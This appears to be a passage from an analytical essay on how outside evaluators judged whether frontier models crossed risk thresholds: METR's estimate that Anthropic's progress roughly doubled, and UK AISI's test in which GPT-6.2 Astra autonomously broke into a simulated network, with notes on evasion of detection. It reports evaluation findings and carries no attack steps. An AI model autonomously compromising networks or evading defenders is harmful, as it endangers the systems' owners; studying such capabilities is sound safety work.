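Anthropic's threshold, quoted earlier, is met when the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". METR investigated this for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not run those models itself and, according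 to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to. It therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements, though it chose how to analyze them.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
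|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the design of the index. Including all developers' models gives a result of 1.4, which is outside the interval.

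Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. An index can show whether progress has sped up only if a point represents the same amount of progress across the scale. Suppose a company's best model gains 15 points one year and 30 the next. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the 30 points might represent no more progress than the earlier 15. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so evaluators can't tell from the data alone which is right.

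METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later gains look too large. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's series more.

A single large jump could also look like a doubled pace. For example, if a company that normally gains 15 points a year got 14 extra points from one unusually good model, it would gain 29 points that year, nearly double, but only 15 the year after. In posts on *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue for a single step by looking only at public models, but that the unreleased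 internal models make this hard to maintain. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic may also have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later increase look bigger. The policy's baseline includes the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research, which could be faster than METR's average for those nineteen months. The threshold also refers to aggregate capabilities, while METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR's results from November 20 give some reason to think that progress on open-ended work is different.

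### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a different explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so perhaps the same technique helped Anthropic a year later.

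This could be partly right without contradicting METR, which already attributes much of the late-2025 change to something other than AI assistance. The disagreement is about why progress stayed fast in 2026. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's argument.

AI's exact share of the speedup may not matter much under the policy's wording, which requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Even 40% might be enough. The share would matter a lot under a stricter threshold that required AI alone to double the pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. A simple check gives a similar figure. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone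 would bring the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times the old one.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had reached a different verdict in August. It wrote in its public risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete task-based tests were becoming saturated.

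METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

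METR is right about this. An estimate of 1.97 can't establish that the true figure is below 2 unless the margin of error is tiny. If the uncertainty were as wide as in METR's main analysis of the index, and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Allowing for Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not nearly enough to rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

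METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous.

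Cotra concluded that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold from her reading of METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy, without making a separate measurement. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She also points out that Anthropic had just told investors, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision not to declare the threshold met when it released Claude Mythos 5.2.

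Based on the measured pace alone, "cannot rule out" seems the best verdict, with the odds that the threshold has been crossed somewhere near even. The best estimate is close to the cut-off, reasonable analyses put it on either side, and the policy's baseline may be stricter than METR's. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding makes Cotra's reading easier to defend than it would be from the index alone. The choice between the two verdicts should make little difference to decisions about precautions.

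### Why twelvefold help can mean only doubled progress

In October, Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This can be consistent with progress that has only doubled, because progress depends on more than researchers' work.

Suppose an experiment takes 48 hours to write and five days to run. An agent that makes the writing 12 times faster cuts it to four hours, so the whole experiment takes about 5.2 days instead of seven. The researcher is right about the twelvefold speedup in writing, but results arrive only about 1.35 times as fast.

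Cotra's simple model, described earlier, gives a similar answer for a whole company. It implies that a twelvefold speedup in labor makes algorithms improve √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress, so if computing power keeps its old pace, the overall pace is

> (1 + 3.5) ÷ 2 = 2.25

or a little more than double.

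Keeping up that pace takes more and more help, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and run out of them sooner when they work faster. Companies normally compensate by hiring people and buying computers. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the rest. Cotra therefore estimates that about tenfold help is needed today, up from the four to nine times that would have been enough to double progress at the start.

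The agreement between 10 and 12 isn't strong confirmation. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Its 2025 trial had already shown that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. Kwa's (2026) estimate from the growth in merged code, described earlier, also points to a large effect. But it depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. So there are reasons to believe the help is large, but the figure of 12 could be far off.

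### What a reader can check

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still compare METR's conclusion with the wording of the policy, redraw the index chart as dprkay did, and see how much the answer changes with different assumptions. They can't check the scores or the reasons for the 80%, or see what persuaded most of the team that the true pace was about double, when the public analyses alone would also allow a much lower one.

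Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the question either. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

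METR also disclosed some problems with its own process. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, and its estimate of the pace of progress does not depend on it. But Anthropic was still able to narrow the investigation after it had begun.

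### The UK institute's network test

AISI's report of December 1 is a much clearer case because the institute built the test and ran the models itself. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate only to 92%.

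If GPT-6.2 Astra's runs are independent and its true success rate were 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be about 5%, so the true rate is probably higher. But all 12 runs were on one network, Zero Energy. Another hundred runs there would narrow the estimate for that network but provide almost no evidence about how many others the model could break into.

Cost was not much of an obstacle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a median cost of about $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which is often quoted, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

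The task was easier than a real attack, partly because the network had automated security controls but nobody monitoring it or responding. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage against active defenders. Irregular measured evasion separately in its September tests and found almost no improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded 51% of the time, to GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 52% of the time. The score on Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws had risen from 85% to 100%. This suggests that a model can become much better at breaking into systems without becoming much better at hiding, so results could be quite different on a network with alert defenders.

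A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI describes the starting point as assumed compromise, meaning that an attacker already has some access to the network. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

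Other conditions could have made the task harder or easier. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways to break in but also less to search through.

AISI nevertheless concluded, with good reason, that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI's definition gives two ways to reach that level, one of which is to devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, and nobody helped them. Both Astra models formed and tested their own ideas, which AISI called "original and experimental security research" and had not seen in its earlier networks. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, so it is reasonable to call it hardened.

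The setup error is the most serious objection, because an end-to-end attack should presumably include getting in. The definition also refers to "targets", and AISI tested only one. If Zero Energy were the only evidence, "cannot rule out" might be the safer verdict. But OpenAI's experts had already seen GPT-6 Astra build working exploits for a hardened browser and an operating system, which is relevant to the other way of reaching Critical. Either way is enough, so the rating can stand despite doubts about one if the evidence for the other is sound. Together, the two sets of results make "crossed" more likely than either would alone.

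Irregular's finding of no successful attacks on fully hardened targets seems to support the opposite verdict, but Irregular tested different targets, and failure on some targets doesn't disprove a genuine success on others. The two evaluators may also mean different things by "hardened". Neither OpenAI's definition nor the results specify a common standard for comparing the targets, so the disagreement may be more about the definition than about what the model can do.

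GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support a much weaker conclusion. The results show a large difference between the models under the same conditions, but they don't show that Sol lacks the ability. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for a while, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They can't score any higher on it, so AISI can use it to compare their capabilities only by time and cost. AISI can't measure how much harder Zero Energy is than the network that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April. The evidence that models crossed a threshold is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how far past it they are.

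### When the tasks find no upper limit

METR (2026) had the same problem in June with Claude Mythos 5, though it was testing whether the model lacked an ability. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not establish an upper limit and wrote that doing so through testing alone would require more hard tasks.

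It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The best direct evidence came from the model's mistakes. It sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Mistakes like these in the first week of a project can waste the rest of it.

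These observations make the conclusion believable but don't rule out many alternatives. METR saw the mistakes in a short test, and better instructions or a second agent checking the work might have prevented some of them. METR's only other evidence was that the model's results fit the existing trend and that a small amount of information from Anthropic suggested the same. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the trend is weak evidence about any one model. METR acknowledged that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

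METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied even more on the developer (METR, 2026). It drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. METR also considered background trends and ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. In one test, METR asked the model to carry out open-ended research and write a report.

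Using the developer's information was sensible, because 212 benchmark scores cover far more than an outsider could test in ten days. It becomes a problem when someone counts the result as a second opinion. In its report on the model, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low and added that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". But METR's findings depended primarily on what Anthropic had told it, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

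An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, or odds of 1 to 4. The developer concludes that it hasn't, and the reader thinks this conclusion is four times as likely if the model really hasn't crossed:

| How the outside evaluator reached the same conclusion | Odds of a crossing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely from the developer's information | 1 to 16 | 6% |
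| From separate evidence of equal strength | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |

If the evaluator only repeats what the developer's data imply, its agreement leaves the probability at 6%. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was somewhere between the two rows, because METR ran some tests and could have noticed inconsistencies in Anthropic's answers, but a reader who assumed full independence would still be too reassured.

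The question METR answered about Mythos 5 was also narrower than Anthropic's threshold. A model can double the pace of research without being able to run a project alone. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had objected that the argument did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. By September, METR had made acceleration its main question, and when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 it also examined whether AI had already dramatically sped up Anthropic's research during the model's development.

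### Sources with a common origin

The first step is to count the separate observations in a group of sources. Bot Mutiny and Lorica both report the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the figure of 1.4 and the share of 80%. Their agreement makes it unlikely that either misread METR, but it doesn't make METR's estimates more accurate. Cotra's argument and dprkay's charts start from the same report. METR's index results are based on Anthropic's scores, so if those scores were wrong, all these sources would be wrong in the same direction. AISI's runs and OpenAI's expert tests are closer to independent, because different people tested Astra on different targets.

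It also helps to ask what each source would prefer to be true. Anthropic's private admission that it might exceed a factor of 2 is more persuasive than its public statement that it didn't, because the admission could bring extra obligations. OpenAI's Critical rating similarly brought delays and stricter security. But companies have mixed motives. Warning investors that a threshold is near protects a company from later complaints that it hid a risk, and it also advertises how advanced its models are. Evaluators have interests too, and METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

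A source with an interest in the verdict can still settle a question if others can check its claim. AISI disclosed its own setup error, so readers can discount the result by the right amount. Anthropic may have been just as honest in its estimates of algorithmic progress, but nobody outside the company can correct them in a similar way. The evaluator should identify the claims that would change the verdict if they were false, then use its limited time and access to check them. For Anthropic's threshold, these include the unreleased models' scores and the pace of progress before AI helped. For Mythos 5, METR needed harder tasks more than another set of scores showing that the model was good at the easier ones.

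Qualifications also tend to get lost when one source summarizes another. METR concluded that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models about twice as fast "on well-specified tasks". AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Most readers would take this to cover all of the models' abilities. Anyone acting on a verdict should therefore check the original wording, and the private version if they have access to it.

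Evaluators also need to say when they reached a verdict. On November 9, METR (2026) published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on September 23. It considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. By publication, METR had finished its eleven weeks at Anthropic and seen much more internal information, so it directed readers to the later assessment for its broader view. A reader who found only the November 9 page and missed the September date in its text could mistake the older, less informed judgment for the newer one.
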